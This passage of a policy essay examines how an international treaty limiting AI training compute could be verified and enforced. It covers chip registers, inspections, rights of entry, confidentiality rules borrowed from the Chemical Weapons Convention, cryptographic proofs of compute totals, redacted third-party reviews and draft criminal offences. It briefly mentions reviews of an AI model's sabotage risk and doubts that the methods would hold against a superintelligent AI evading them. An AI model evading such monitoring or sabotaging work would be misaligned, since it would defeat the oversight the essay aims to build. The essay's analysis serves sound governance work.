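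Rented chips can be counted twice, because the owner and the customer may both report them. Suppose Halden, in Norway, owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to Tamarack, in Canada. If Norway declares 2,000 and Canada declares 500, the international register shows 2,500. Inspectors who then found only 2,000 could not tell whether 500 chips had been counted twice or hidden. It is worse if each country assumes the other will report the rented chips and neither does. The state where the chips are should declare them, and the customer's state should refer to that entry without adding to the total. The American reporting rules Belfield described in 2024 covered large foreign cloud jobs in data centres owned by US companies. Such reports are a useful cross-check, provided the register marks them as rentals.

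Governments will be most tempted to leave military sites out of their declarations. The CWC does not generally exempt these sites, and a state that produces Schedule 1 chemicals for protection against chemical attack must specifically identify the facility. The draft by Scher and colleagues also covers every large cluster in a party's jurisdiction, though it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites.

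A written duty to declare does not guarantee a complete declaration. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile. But by May 2026, a search supported by the new Syrian authorities had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW (2026) reported that at least two of the locations inspectors visited in 2025 could also be declarable.

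Governments might accept a shorter declaration form for military data centres that gives the location, capacity and responsible officer but doesn't describe the work. Other parties would then at least know which sites to ask about. Without it, they would depend on their intelligence services, which Scher and colleagues think can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A military cluster half that size could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

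## Checking declarations through monitoring and inspection

An inspector in a declared data centre can count the chips, read the logs and question the staff, but this does little to reveal a data centre that the state left off its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones as separate tasks. They also warn that verification is only as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught.

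### Confirming declared activity

Inspectors first check that the declared chips are on site and stay there. They compare serial numbers with the register, install cameras and watch the exits. Nuclear inspectors have long done this kind of work. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

A chip count doesn't show what the chips are computing. Inspectors could find out by reading the code. This requires no new technology, but it exposes a developer's methods to foreign officials. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways to get similar assurance with less access.

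One way to check a declaration is to repeat part of the declared work. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, load the copy from the start of each, repeat the training on a separate cluster and check that the result matches the next copy. In the specimen declaration, the Canadian company Tamarack trained on 500 H100s in Norway for 14 days. If it had saved a copy every hour, there would be 336 intervals. If the records for a tenth of the intervals were false, re-running 22 intervals would expose at least one false record about 90% of the time. A separate cluster of 50 H100s would take about nine days to re-run them.

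Re-running the declared training shows that it took place as described, but not that the chips were used for nothing else. It also requires a cluster that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code. Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster as an open problem.

To look for undeclared work, inspectors can add up all the verified activity at a site and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period, which power meters and other sensors help them estimate. The margin of error makes this difficult. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 5% equals 5,000 H100s working full time, which could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days. Even honest figures may not match, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The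 method therefore suits a high ban threshold much better than a low one.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, whereas a small group can answer users' questions by itself. An operator could wire its chips in groups of 128 with only slow links between groups, and inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without needing to see any code. However, the slow links might rule out image and video services, and better methods of training over slow connections would make the limit less effective. A treaty that banned training at 10²⁴ FLOP would also require much smaller groups, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach that level in about three months.

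Chip-based reporting would reduce the need for visits. A chip could sign records of its work with a secret digital key, or prove roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers at known locations. Existing chips have some of these features, but nobody has shown that their keys would stay secret from a government with physical access to the hardware. Fitting a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each existing chip might avoid the need to replace them all.

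### Finding undeclared activity

Supply records are the best starting point for finding undeclared chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Investigators can subtract the number of chips on the international register from the number manufacturers have sold. They then know how many chips are missing, but not where they are. This count is more reliable for new chips than for the millions sold before anyone tracked them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

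Satellites and electricity data can locate large sites, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they can locate smaller ones. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a 2023 study they cite estimated that about 500 data centres worldwide could draw more than 10 megawatts. Satellite images are also unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips. They think a search for buildings may work above 50,000 chips, while the later treaty draft, also led by Scher, puts the figure at around 10,000. The preferred method in both papers is to track chips from the factory onwards, with searches as a supplement.

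The draft's appendix sets target dates for bringing clusters of each size under monitoring.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date after entry into force | Most useful methods for foreign checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, supply records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 | Supply records, inspections, whistleblowers |
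| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 | Supply records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 | Supply records, whistleblowers |

The target dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to complete a prohibited run. States must still declare every cluster above 16 H100s within 120 days, so checks on the smallest clusters could come more than a year after they are declared.

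Whistleblowers appear in every row because they can report a site of any size. The draft obliges parties to protect them from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and treat any confidentiality agreement that would silence them as void. Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make a broad programme of interviews practical. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well either method would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. The draft lets the interviewee's own government oversee the interview, which makes candour less likely. It would be better to adopt Scher and Thiergart's recommendation of neutral conditions and guarantees of safety.

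### Readiness and assumptions

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design each method and put it into use.

| Method | What it can establish | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Declared chips are present | Under 1 year | Inspectors need access to every site |
| Joint monitoring of exits | Chips have not left | Under 2 years | Does not show what the chips compute |
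| Slow links between groups of chips | Groups are not training together | Under 1 year | Restricts some lawful services |
| Re-running declared work | The declared run took place as described | 1–5 years | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years | Keys may not be secure against states |
| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the design |
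| Satellite images | Large sites exist | Under 1 year | Cannot identify AI chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Under 1 year | Depends on people coming forward |

The estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the cheats are governments able to spend billions of dollars on evasion. The authors call their assumptions about political will and technology very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. They also doubt that the methods would work against a superintelligent AI trying to evade them.

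The estimates date from November 2024, but the times are better counted from when governments begin serious work than from that date. A year after the estimates appeared, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure reporting from chips.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, group verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so the system could still work if one failed. But determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve many problems, including how to detect hidden flaws in chip designs and false training records.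 The layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

The six-layer scheme is designed for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The scheme might therefore support a treaty that banned training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but it gives much less assurance about a ban at 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues think built-in chip features and devices between chips might also reveal smaller uses, but these methods are among those that still need the most work.

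A treaty that came into force in the next year or two would depend mainly on inspectors, cameras and informants, and therefore on whether inspectors could enter the buildings.

### The legal right to enter

A treaty can oblige Norway to admit inspectors, but if Norwegian law gives them no right of entry, the owner of a data centre can lawfully turn them away, which puts Norway in breach. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires parties to provide access to declared and suspected sites, but has no provisions on warrants or powers of entry under national law.

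*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a model agreement between the United States and China under which national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and request access if the evidence suggested a violation.

The licence is the simplest legal basis for inspecting declared sites. An operator could agree, as a condition of its licence, to admit national officials and accompanying foreign inspectors at any hour, keep its logs for several years and make staff available for questions. If it refused, the authority could suspend the licence.

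The owner of an undeclared cluster has no licence and has not agreed to inspection. Inspectors therefore need a statute that lets them enter the site, and in many countries they also need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. It also held that they could get one without evidence of an offence, by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

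Among other limits on inspections, the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires officials to ask first for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. The criminal warrant requires probable cause to suspect a violation. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 relies less on the courts. A minister's authorisation gives the inspectors a right of entry, and obstructing them is an offence.

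The American approach protects owners better but could cause difficulty for an AI treaty, because the evidence about a secret data centre may come from a foreign intelligence service that will not let a judge see it. Drafters could provide for closed hearings and a judge on call, and specify what the international body must certify in its request. A treaty clause might read: "Each Party shall ensure that its law permits entry to any suspected site within 24 hours of a request, whether or not the occupier consents."

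The penalty for refusing entry needs to be at least as severe as the penalty for the violation the owner might be hiding. Otherwise, a company with an illegal training run in progress would do better to refuse entry and pay the fine. The statute should also let officials secure the building and its records while they wait for a warrant.

### Routine and challenge inspections

The CWC has separate procedures for routine checks and for suspected violations.

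| | Routine, Schedule 2 site | Routine, Schedule 3 site | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | To check the declaration | To check the declaration | Another party suspects a violation |
| Notice | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 12 hours before arrival in the country |
| Entry | On arrival | On arrival | Within 108 hours of arrival in the country |
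| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours | 84 hours |

The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. Its notice periods work for chemical plants because production equipment is hard to remove and chemicals leave traces. In a data centre, the main evidence of past training is in the logs, so five days' notice is acceptable only if the operator cannot alter the logs without being detected. This is a strong reason to require tamper-evident records and to keep cameras or staff permanently at the largest sites.

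By 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no party had ever requested a challenge inspection. The more likely explanation is that a request is a public accusation, and the government making it risks retaliation, as well as embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Supporters can argue instead that the threat of an inspection deters cheating, but this is hard to prove or disprove. States have preferred less confrontational procedures. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance in Britain instead of requesting a challenge inspection in Russia.

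Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the CWC's but changed the voting rule. A CWC inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, whereas their draft requires every council member to agree before an inspection can proceed. States would probably use this version even less often, since a government considering a request would also have to expect a veto.

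A fixed annual quota would let states inspect each other without alleging a violation. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year on this basis. The draft by Scher and colleagues already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year on any party's territory. Negotiators could let the other side make some of these inspections without giving a reason.

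The size of the inspection quota would be a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check. More inspections would also expose more secrets, and managed access can limit that exposure but not prevent it.

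### From a discrepancy to a consequence

Suppose Japan notices that a Norwegian warehouse, absent from the international register, is drawing 3 megawatts. That is enough for at least 2,000 H100s, which could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just under six days.

Suppose Japan suspects that a warehouse in Norway holds undeclared AI chips. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Japan can ask Norway for an explanation. Norway must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. If Norway replies on the fifth day that the warehouse is a cold store and Japan is not satisfied, Japan can ask for a challenge inspection. The executive council has no deadline for deciding. If it takes two days to agree, Norway then has 24 hours to give access, so inspectors might not enter until the eighth day. If 2,000 H100s had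 been training in the warehouse throughout, they would have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 24-hour rule accounts for only one of those eight days. Japan could save five of them by requesting the inspection immediately, which the draft permits if Japan's information is credible. The inspectors would then arrive on the third day, with the run at about half the ban threshold. A firm deadline for the council's decision would speed up the process more than shortening the 24 hours would.

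While Norway arranges access, officials from another party may watch the warehouse and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. Few legal systems would let foreign officials search people on a public road, so the Norwegian statute should give that job to the police, with the foreign officials present. The national authority applies for a warrant the same evening. Japan and Norway must both approve the inspection team, which could cause further delay unless they have already agreed on a list of names.

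The inspectors look for AI chips inside the building. If it is a cold store for fish and has no AI chips, they report this and leave. If they find 2,000 H100s, they compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and the manufacturer's sales records, copy the logs and question the staff. Norway must also halt any unreported training run above the oversight threshold.

If Norway refused to admit inspectors, they would have nothing to report, but other parties would still have grounds to act. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and that other parties can presume the refusal hides a worse violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

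The right consequence depends on how the chips got to the warehouse. If a data-centre company moved registered chips there without giving the required 14 days' notice, a corrected declaration and a fine would probably be enough. If a company hid the cluster from the Norwegian authorities, Norway should prosecute the company. Norway would still be in breach, because the draft treaty obliges each party to ensure that every large cluster is declared. If Norwegian ministers knew about the site, the other parties would have reason to doubt the rest of Norway's declarations.

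The draft gives the council the same options in all three cases: extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, or a recommendation that parties take Protective Actions. Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. For example, they could reserve sanctions for governments that conceal a site or refuse entry, and respond to late notices with fines and more frequent visits.

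## Protecting trade secrets in declarations and inspections

Inspectors who learn enough to tell whether a developer has broken the treaty will usually also have seen information a competitor would pay for. If governments expect inspection findings to reach rival laboratories, they will refuse inspections or narrow them until they are useless. Leaks would also weaken the treaty's limits. A stolen training method that cut the necessary computation to a third would weaken every FLOP threshold as much as about a year of progress at the slower rate.

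### What inspectors need to see

Inspectors can often do their job without reading a trade secret. Sometimes a summary is enough, or proof that a file has not changed since the developer declared it.

| Information | What disclosure would cost | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Others could run the model without paying to train it | Test results, and proof that the file has not changed |
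| Training code | A rival could repeat the run | To read it on site if the treaty restricts methods; otherwise proof that it has not changed |
| Training data | Loss of personal records, licensed works and costly collections | A summary, random samples, and proof that the rest has not changed |
| Algorithms | Rivals could get the same ability from less computation | A yes or no on whether the method is permitted |
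| Chip counts | Competitors learn the company's capacity, and enemies learn what to attack | The actual figures |
| Customer work | Broken contracts and lost customers | Total computation for each customer, under a code number |
| Military use | An adversary learns about capabilities and plans | The site's capacity, and a yes or no on large training runs |

Model weights are easier to protect during an inspection than algorithms. A trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, so banning storage devices and searching people at the door offer reasonable protection. An algorithm, however, may fit into a sentence that an inspector can remember. The only good way to protect it is to let very few people read the code, and to use tests instead of reading the code wherever tests are sufficient.

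Chip counts are less valuable commercially, but governments may guard them more closely because a register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. This is especially true under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

### The chemical industry's confidentiality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs and gives its director-general the main responsibility for protecting it. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general thinks a leak could cause damage. The OPCW (2017) divides such information into three levels in its detailed confidentiality policy.

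| Level | Effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the interests of a state, a company or the convention | General reports on verification |
| Protected | Could cause substantial damage | Unpublished production methods; inspection reports |
| Highly protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples, site plans and customer lists |

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, a state chooses the classification level of its own declarations, but a high level does not keep other governments from seeing them. The OPCW routinely shares each party's declarations with all the others so that they can judge compliance for themselves. The policy also forbids states from using secrecy to conceal violations.

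The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement bars it from passing what it learns to other states, though it may give its Board of Governors specific information that the Board needs. Other governments therefore rely on the agency's conclusions instead of reading the declarations. The agency will also examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. An AI treaty could share national totals with every party and give the details of each site only to the inspectors who need them.

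Under the annex, each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see, and the OPCW must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see that state's secrets. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and the annex itself forbids them to disclose secrets even after their employment ends. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. An AI treaty should also bar former staff from working for a frontier developer for perhaps two years, because a former inspector could use a training method learned during inspections to help a new employer without publishing it.

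### Managed access in a data centre

Managed access lets a site protect unrelated secrets while inspectors check compliance. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose a number of rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion of non-compliance some other way.

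Much of this would work in a data centre. The operator could cover screens and customers' labels while inspectors counted chips, and let them choose 20 of 400 racks to examine more closely. Documents that inspectors need only during the visit could stay on site, just as the OPCW annex allows a chemical plant to keep plans and photographs locked up there.

The limit on chemical analysis is harder to apply to AI. OPCW inspectors can set an instrument to report only matches with a list of chemicals, so a company's other products stay secret. Nobody has a comparable instrument for recognising prohibited training. Inspectors would need a program that examined the logs or code and reported only whether the training was prohibited, and both sides would have to trust it.

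Negotiators should settle as many of the terms of access as possible in advance. The CWC uses facility agreements, which specify where inspectors may go in a particular plant, which records they may read and where confidential papers stay. The operator of a large data centre could negotiate one when applying for a licence. There is no time to negotiate one for a suspected site, and an argument about which rooms to open could use up most of the 24 hours that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for giving access.

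### Investigating a leak

The OPCW's director-general must investigate whenever a state alleges a leak or there is good reason to suspect one. If the first review finds a case to answer, the director-general can suspend a staff member or cut off their access while the investigation continues. An investigation that lasts more than three months requires a progress report. The final report comes in two versions, a full one for those directly involved and an edited one for any party that asks.

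Punishments include the usual staff discipline and, in serious cases, a waiver of the employee's immunity from prosecution. The OPCW can censure former employees, bar them from future jobs there or withhold money it owes them. A state that disputes the findings can take the case to a special confidentiality commission.

A company has no right to start this procedure itself, and the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. These limits may be tolerable for a chemical plant, but a frontier developer could lose a method that cost billions of dollars to develop. An AI treaty could let companies file complaints through their national authorities and could create a compensation fund financed by the parties. The fund would probably need a fixed ceiling because a lost method would be difficult to value.

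The best-known leak from the OPCW exposed the organisation's internal documents, not a company's secrets. The documents, which appeared online in 2019, came from its investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The organisation concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Both had disputed the official findings, and their supporters regarded them as whistleblowers. AI inspectors will also disagree about ambiguous evidence, and they are less likely to go to the press if they can attach a written dissent to the report.

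### Answering a question without copying the file

Supervised viewing is the simplest option for AI, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already provides for it. The site logs inspectors' access, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Governments could start this immediately, but people can read only a tiny part of a modern training set. Reading nonstop at 300 words a minute, one person would need about 95,000 years to finish a set of 20 trillion tokens.

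Inspectors need software to search a developer's data, and the developer needs assurance that the software will not copy it. A secure computing environment is a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only a program both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart suggest using one to test models. The inspector would not see the model's parameters, and the developer could not train the model to pass because it would not see the test questions. A fingerprint of the model file would confirm that the tested model was the one the developer had declared.

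NVIDIA already offers this kind of protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. Baker and colleagues add that a government may distrust a chip from a rival's supplier, so they want designs that each side can examine in full and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design.

The program could report only a yes or no, such as whether a run stayed below the ban threshold. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment based on a similar idea. It measured secret nuclear material behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a red or green light. The equipment never went into regular use. The owner of the material had to believe that the device leaked nothing, and the inspector had to believe that it could not be rigged.

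Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Ten questions that each halve the possible range narrow a figure to about a thousandth of the original range. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

### Proving a compute total

Suppose Tamarack, the Canadian company in the specimen declaration, must show that its 14-day run on 500 H100s stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the usual 50% utilisation but could perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ at their theoretical peak, so the chip count alone does not prove that the run stayed below the limit. Tamarack does not want a foreign government to see its code or its hourly logs, which would show every failure and change of plan.

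Tamarack keeps the hourly records that inspectors would need to re-run its training, including the number of operations performed. It adds a random number to each record, so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses against the record's fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to the international body. After 14 days, the body holds 336 fingerprints. They don't reveal the records, but if Tamarack later changed a record, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

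Tamarack also sends a commitment to each hour's FLOP figure. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding a number while preventing the sender from changing it. In a scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, the commitment to a figure *m* is:

C = gᵐ × hʳ, keeping only the remainder after division by p

Here *r* is a fresh random number, and *g*, *h* and *p* are public. Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden figures. With the toy values g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, Tamarack could commit to 3 units of computation with r = 5, which gives 12, and to 4 units with r = 2, which gives 6. Their product is 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. A single commitment to 7 units with r = 7 also gives 3. The body can therefore confirm the total of 7 without learning the 3 or the 4. Real systems use far larger numbers, because anyone could break this example by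 trial and error.

At the end of the run, Tamarack reveals only the total FLOP and the sum of its random numbers. The body multiplies the 336 commitments and checks that the product matches the revealed totals. The body also needs proof that no hourly figure is negative, since a negative entry could cancel out an overrun. The cryptocurrency Monero already uses both techniques to hide the size of payments while showing that they add up.

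So far, Tamarack has proved only that its own figures add up to the total. To test whether those figures are true, inspectors wait until the last fingerprint arrives, then pick five hours at random and re-run them on a cluster that both sides trust. This takes about two days on 50 H100s.

Five hours are enough because Tamarack would have to falsify most of the records to hide a large excess. Even at peak speed, each false hourly record could hide only about 1.8 × 10²¹ extra FLOP. Concealing a total above 10²⁴ FLOP would require falsifying at least 226 of the 336 records. A random sample of five would include at least one of these more than 99% of the time. A run declared just below the threshold would need a larger sample, because a few false records could hide the excess.

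The proof covers only the declared model, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' capacity. Repeating a training run can also produce slightly different numbers, so the parties would have to agree in advance how closely the results must match.

| Option | Already in use for | Still unsolved for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised viewing | Chemical and nuclear inspections | Inspectors can remember what they read |
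| File fingerprints | Everyday software security | Showing that the record describes the real run |
| Hidden totals | Cryptocurrency payments | Linking the figures to what the chips did |
| Secure computing environments | Commercial cloud services | Protection against a state that has the chip |
| Yes-or-no results | Restricted chemical analysis | A program that both sides trust |

A first treaty would have to rely on supervised viewing and fingerprints. Negotiators could require developers to fingerprint their training records from the first day, at almost no cost, even if the trusted cluster for checking the records did not yet exist. Developers would have to keep the records so that inspectors could test them once the cluster was ready.

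### Passing everything to Washington and Beijing

Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Each country could then check the other for itself, but the rule is too broad.

Article IV lets the technical body request copies of a model, including its parameters, during and after training. Passing on these copies would hand a Canadian company's model to two foreign governments. Under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but the draft doesn't specify which article prevails.

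Whistleblowers would be in more danger than companies. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret training run to the technical body, Article X would require the body to forward the report to the Chinese government. The article also requires the body to protect informants' identities, but if only six people knew about the run, the report could identify its author even without a name. For similar reasons, American intelligence officials would hesitate to share a satellite image or an intercepted message that the body had to forward to Beijing.

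UN inspections in Iraq showed how suspicion of spying can damage an inspection body. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made its accusation much harder to dismiss. The commission had already left Iraq and never returned.

The first version of MIRI's draft took nearly the opposite approach. The agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give all parties enough information to judge the finding. This protects companies better, but requires the United States and China to trust the agency's judgement about whether there is a violation to report.

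A narrower rule would serve both purposes by having the technical body pass on chip registers, compute totals, test results and inspection findings in full, but hold back code, parameters, informants' reports and intelligence from other states. The two powers would lose little, because their own inspectors must already approve every run above the oversight threshold on site, where they can examine the code. From informants' reports, the body could send each government only the location and the suspected violation, after removing details that might identify the source.

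### Redactions and public assurance

Secrecy also affects people who will never see an inspection file, including members of parliament who must decide whether the treaty is working. AI companies' current arrangements with outside assessors suggest how public inspection reports might be restricted. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors that let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

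The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, benchmarks and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

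Readers outside the company can do little to check that estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

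Anthropic's reason may be sincere, and a treaty meant to slow dangerous development would have the same reason to keep such methods secret. But redactions can make a company look better than the full evidence would. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its October review of the company's argument about misalignment, METR found that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

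Earlier reviews show how an assessor can limit the damage. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, covering both the redactions and the company's argument. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that drew on private evidence, so readers could at least tell which ones they had to take on trust.

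A treaty should let the developer propose redactions but give the national authority the final decision, and the international body should have the right to object. Inspectors would publish their conclusion on compliance, state whether it depended on secret evidence and record any disagreement among themselves. The public could not check the secret evidence, but it would know that officials from rival governments had read the same unredacted file and whether they agreed.

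## Prohibiting and punishing banned development

A court can punish the people behind a banned training run only if national law had already made it an offence. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires states to enact "penal legislation", which may impose criminal or administrative sanctions, according to the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998). States define the offences and set the penalties themselves.

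That works well enough for chemical weapons, because almost everyone already regards making nerve gas as a serious crime. Engineers have no comparable instinct that a training run becomes criminal somewhere between 9 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An AI treaty therefore has to specify the act, the state of mind that makes it a crime, who can be liable, the range of penalties and which states can prosecute.

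### Three draft offences

The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers sample wording for national laws. It leaves the penalty and the level of intent blank, though for intent it suggests "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence". In an AI treaty, such blanks would let one state imprison people for carelessness that another did not punish at all. The table fills in both blanks for three offences, with illustrative penalties.

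| | Unlicensed training | False declaration | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Beginning or continuing a run above the oversight threshold without a licence | Giving the national authority false or misleading information about a covered run or facility | Blocking inspectors who have a right of entry; altering, hiding or destroying records |
| State of mind | Knowing that the run needs a licence, or ignoring an obvious risk that it does | Knowing that the information is false, or not caring whether it is true | Intending to hinder the inspection |
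| Who can be liable | The company, whoever ordered the run, and a data-centre operator who knew | The company, whoever signed, and whoever supplied the false figures | Anyone, including public officials |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years, or 10 above the ban threshold | 5 years | 10 years |
| Who can prosecute | The state with the chips, and the home state of the person or company | The state that received the declaration, and the signatory's home state | The state with the site, and the offender's home state |

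To convict someone of unlicensed training, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted to build superintelligence. The offence also begins when the training run starts, so police could act before the run reached the ban threshold.

False declarations would often be easier to prove than banned development itself, because the authority already holds the document. The OPCW kit puts them in the same offence as every other failure to comply with the licensing or declaration rules. If an AI law copied this, a clerk who filed three days late would commit the same crime as a manager who hid 5,000 chips. Late filing should carry its own, much smaller penalty.

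The maximum sentence for obstructing an inspection needs to be as long as the one for training above the ban threshold. Otherwise, a company could escape the heavier punishment by wiping the logs. The OPCW kit does not punish people for refusing to admit inspectors before a court has issued a search warrant. An AI statute could keep that exemption, but it should make destroying records a crime as soon as the owner learns that an inspection is coming.

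The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to its own citizens anywhere in the world, but not to its companies abroad. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a Canadian engineer who worked on a banned training run in a country outside the treaty could go to prison in Canada while the Canadian firm that paid for the run went free. The AI treaty should extend the duty to companies headquartered in a party. Sweden went further than the convention requires and gave its courts power to try anyone for chemical weapons crimes, regardless of nationality or where the crime took place.

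Several states may be able to bring charges over the same banned training run, for example when a Canadian company rents chips in Norway and employs engineers in India. The state where the chips are located should normally prosecute first, because it has the logs and can seize the hardware.

### What happens when a statute copies the treaty

When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, it copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. The definition covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose. That wording suited an agreement between governments concerned with chemical warfare, but it worked badly when prosecutors applied it to Carol Anne Bond, who went to her rival's home at least 24 times to spread chemicals and caused one minor thumb burn.

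In *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the government's reading of "chemical weapon" would make a criminal of a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. He relied on the term's ordinary meaning, and on a rule that Congress must be clear if it wants federal law to take over crimes that states normally punish. Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the definition perfectly clear. In his view, the majority had replaced it with a test so uncertain that people could no longer tell what was a felony.

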